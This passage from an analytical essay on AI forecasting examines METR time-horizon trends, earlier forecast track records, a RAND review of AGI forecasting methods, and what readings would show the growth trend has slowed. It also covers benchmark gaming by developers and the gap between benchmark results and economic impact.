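A better test is to wait for new models. In March 2025, METR suggested, based on six models, that progress had sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the models released since then confirmed this, with time horizons doubling about every three and a half months. This is much stronger evidence than any test on the original six, because nobody could have chosen the date of the speed-up to fit models that didn't exist yet. The speed-up also appears on METR's old task suite, so it isn't just a result of changing the tasks.

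Sceptics who announce a slowdown after two disappointing releases make the same mistake in the opposite direction. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. It gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR's measurements don't clearly separate, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly better and was released fifteen months later.

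### The record of earlier forecasts

The month-long claim can be compared with other extrapolations of task length, but there are few. METR's extrapolation, which had task length doubling every seven months, underestimated the pace of progress. So did a forecast for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers expected these models' time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. *AI 2027* slightly overestimated the pace. This is only a weak reason to lean towards the earlier dates, because the three forecasts were made within eighteen months of one another and are hardly independent.

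Some early forecasts of general AI have already failed, but most recent ones give dates that are still in the future, so nobody can yet judge their accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviews the forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of its first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report cites an analysis of 95 old predictions in which the experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put general AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

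The review also finds that small teams build the influential forecasting models and outsiders rarely try to reproduce them. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, compares the compute used for AI with estimates of the compute used by the brain, which vary by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups replicate such models, build rivals to them, and look for assumptions that would make them fail.

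The review rates the growth of compute and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and any specific date as a weak one. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate. I would put less weight on the shift than the review does. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models can all move together because forecasters have seen the same chart, and the review itself warns that they share social networks and errors.

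Its most useful proposal is to hold forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that people build a track record on questions that resolve. The month-long claim is about the right size for such a tournament.

### What would count as a bend

The forecaster should write down in advance which readings would show that the trend had bent, or any disappointing figure can be put down to noise. These are the horizons to expect from the best model, starting from 12 hours in February 2026:

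| Assumption | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | 160 hours | 640 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 80 hours | 220 hours | 620 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days | 36 hours | 66 hours | 120 hours |
| Plateau at, say, 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, it can distinguish two growth curves only once they are a factor of four apart. The fastest and slowest of the three curves are that far apart by mid-December 2026, but the curves that double every four months and every seven months aren't until late September 2027. In May 2027, when the four-month curve reaches one working month, the seven-month curve is at 57 hours, and a single measurement could fit both.

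By late September 2027 the two curves give about 350 and 88 hours, and the dividing line between them is 175 hours, close to a working month. The claim is therefore a better test of the four-month trend with a September deadline than with a May one. If no model has reached a working month by then, the trend has slowed.

This rule must not treat a missing measurement as evidence of slow progress. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The forecaster also has to decide how to treat models that a company builds but doesn't release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because a pause for safety reasons would flatten the curve of public models without showing that anyone had reached a technical limit.

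By November 2026, none of the dates projected for the working month had arrived, and measurements since February had done little to distinguish the three growth rates. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, fits all three. The rates give 20, 27 and 37 hours for the end of June, all within the 5-to-40-hour range of METR's usual figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from METR's newer tasks can extend the old trend line only if enough models have been measured on both suites.

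### What the procedure cannot do

No test on past data can reveal a technique that nobody has invented. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it keeps growing until the last one, but past data don't show which point is the last. The procedure can only help a forecaster notice quickly that a new technique has arrived, or that an expected one hasn't.

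It also can't correct a measure that developers train towards. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks, with publicly known topics. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that six years of earlier models and similar trends in other data also support exponential progress. That is true, but a forecast starts from the latest models. When METR checked its results with unpublished tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. This suggests that memorized answers had little effect, but the check can't detect practice on the same kind of problem. Sarma and colleagues recall a cruder case, in which Meta entered a public ranking with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation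 and that differed substantially from the one it released.

Forecasts also affect what they predict. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart has presumably convinced many people that AI will repay investment, and also helped rally support for slowing AI down. Investors who expect the trend to continue may help to extend it, while politicians who expect the same may try to prove the forecast wrong, as in Chesterton's game Cheat the Prophet.

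A forecast can be right about test results and still be wrong about economic effects. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that AI with a measured horizon of about an hour had not automated many jobs that take people only minutes because horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and because a 50% chance of success isn't good enough for most employers. METR adds that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have headlined its results on tasks closer to real engineering work.

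In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect labour to be fully automated until 2116. Part of this gap comes from how the survey worded the questions. Still, a prediction about jobs or wages has to be stated separately, with its own level and date, and tested by measuring jobs or wages.
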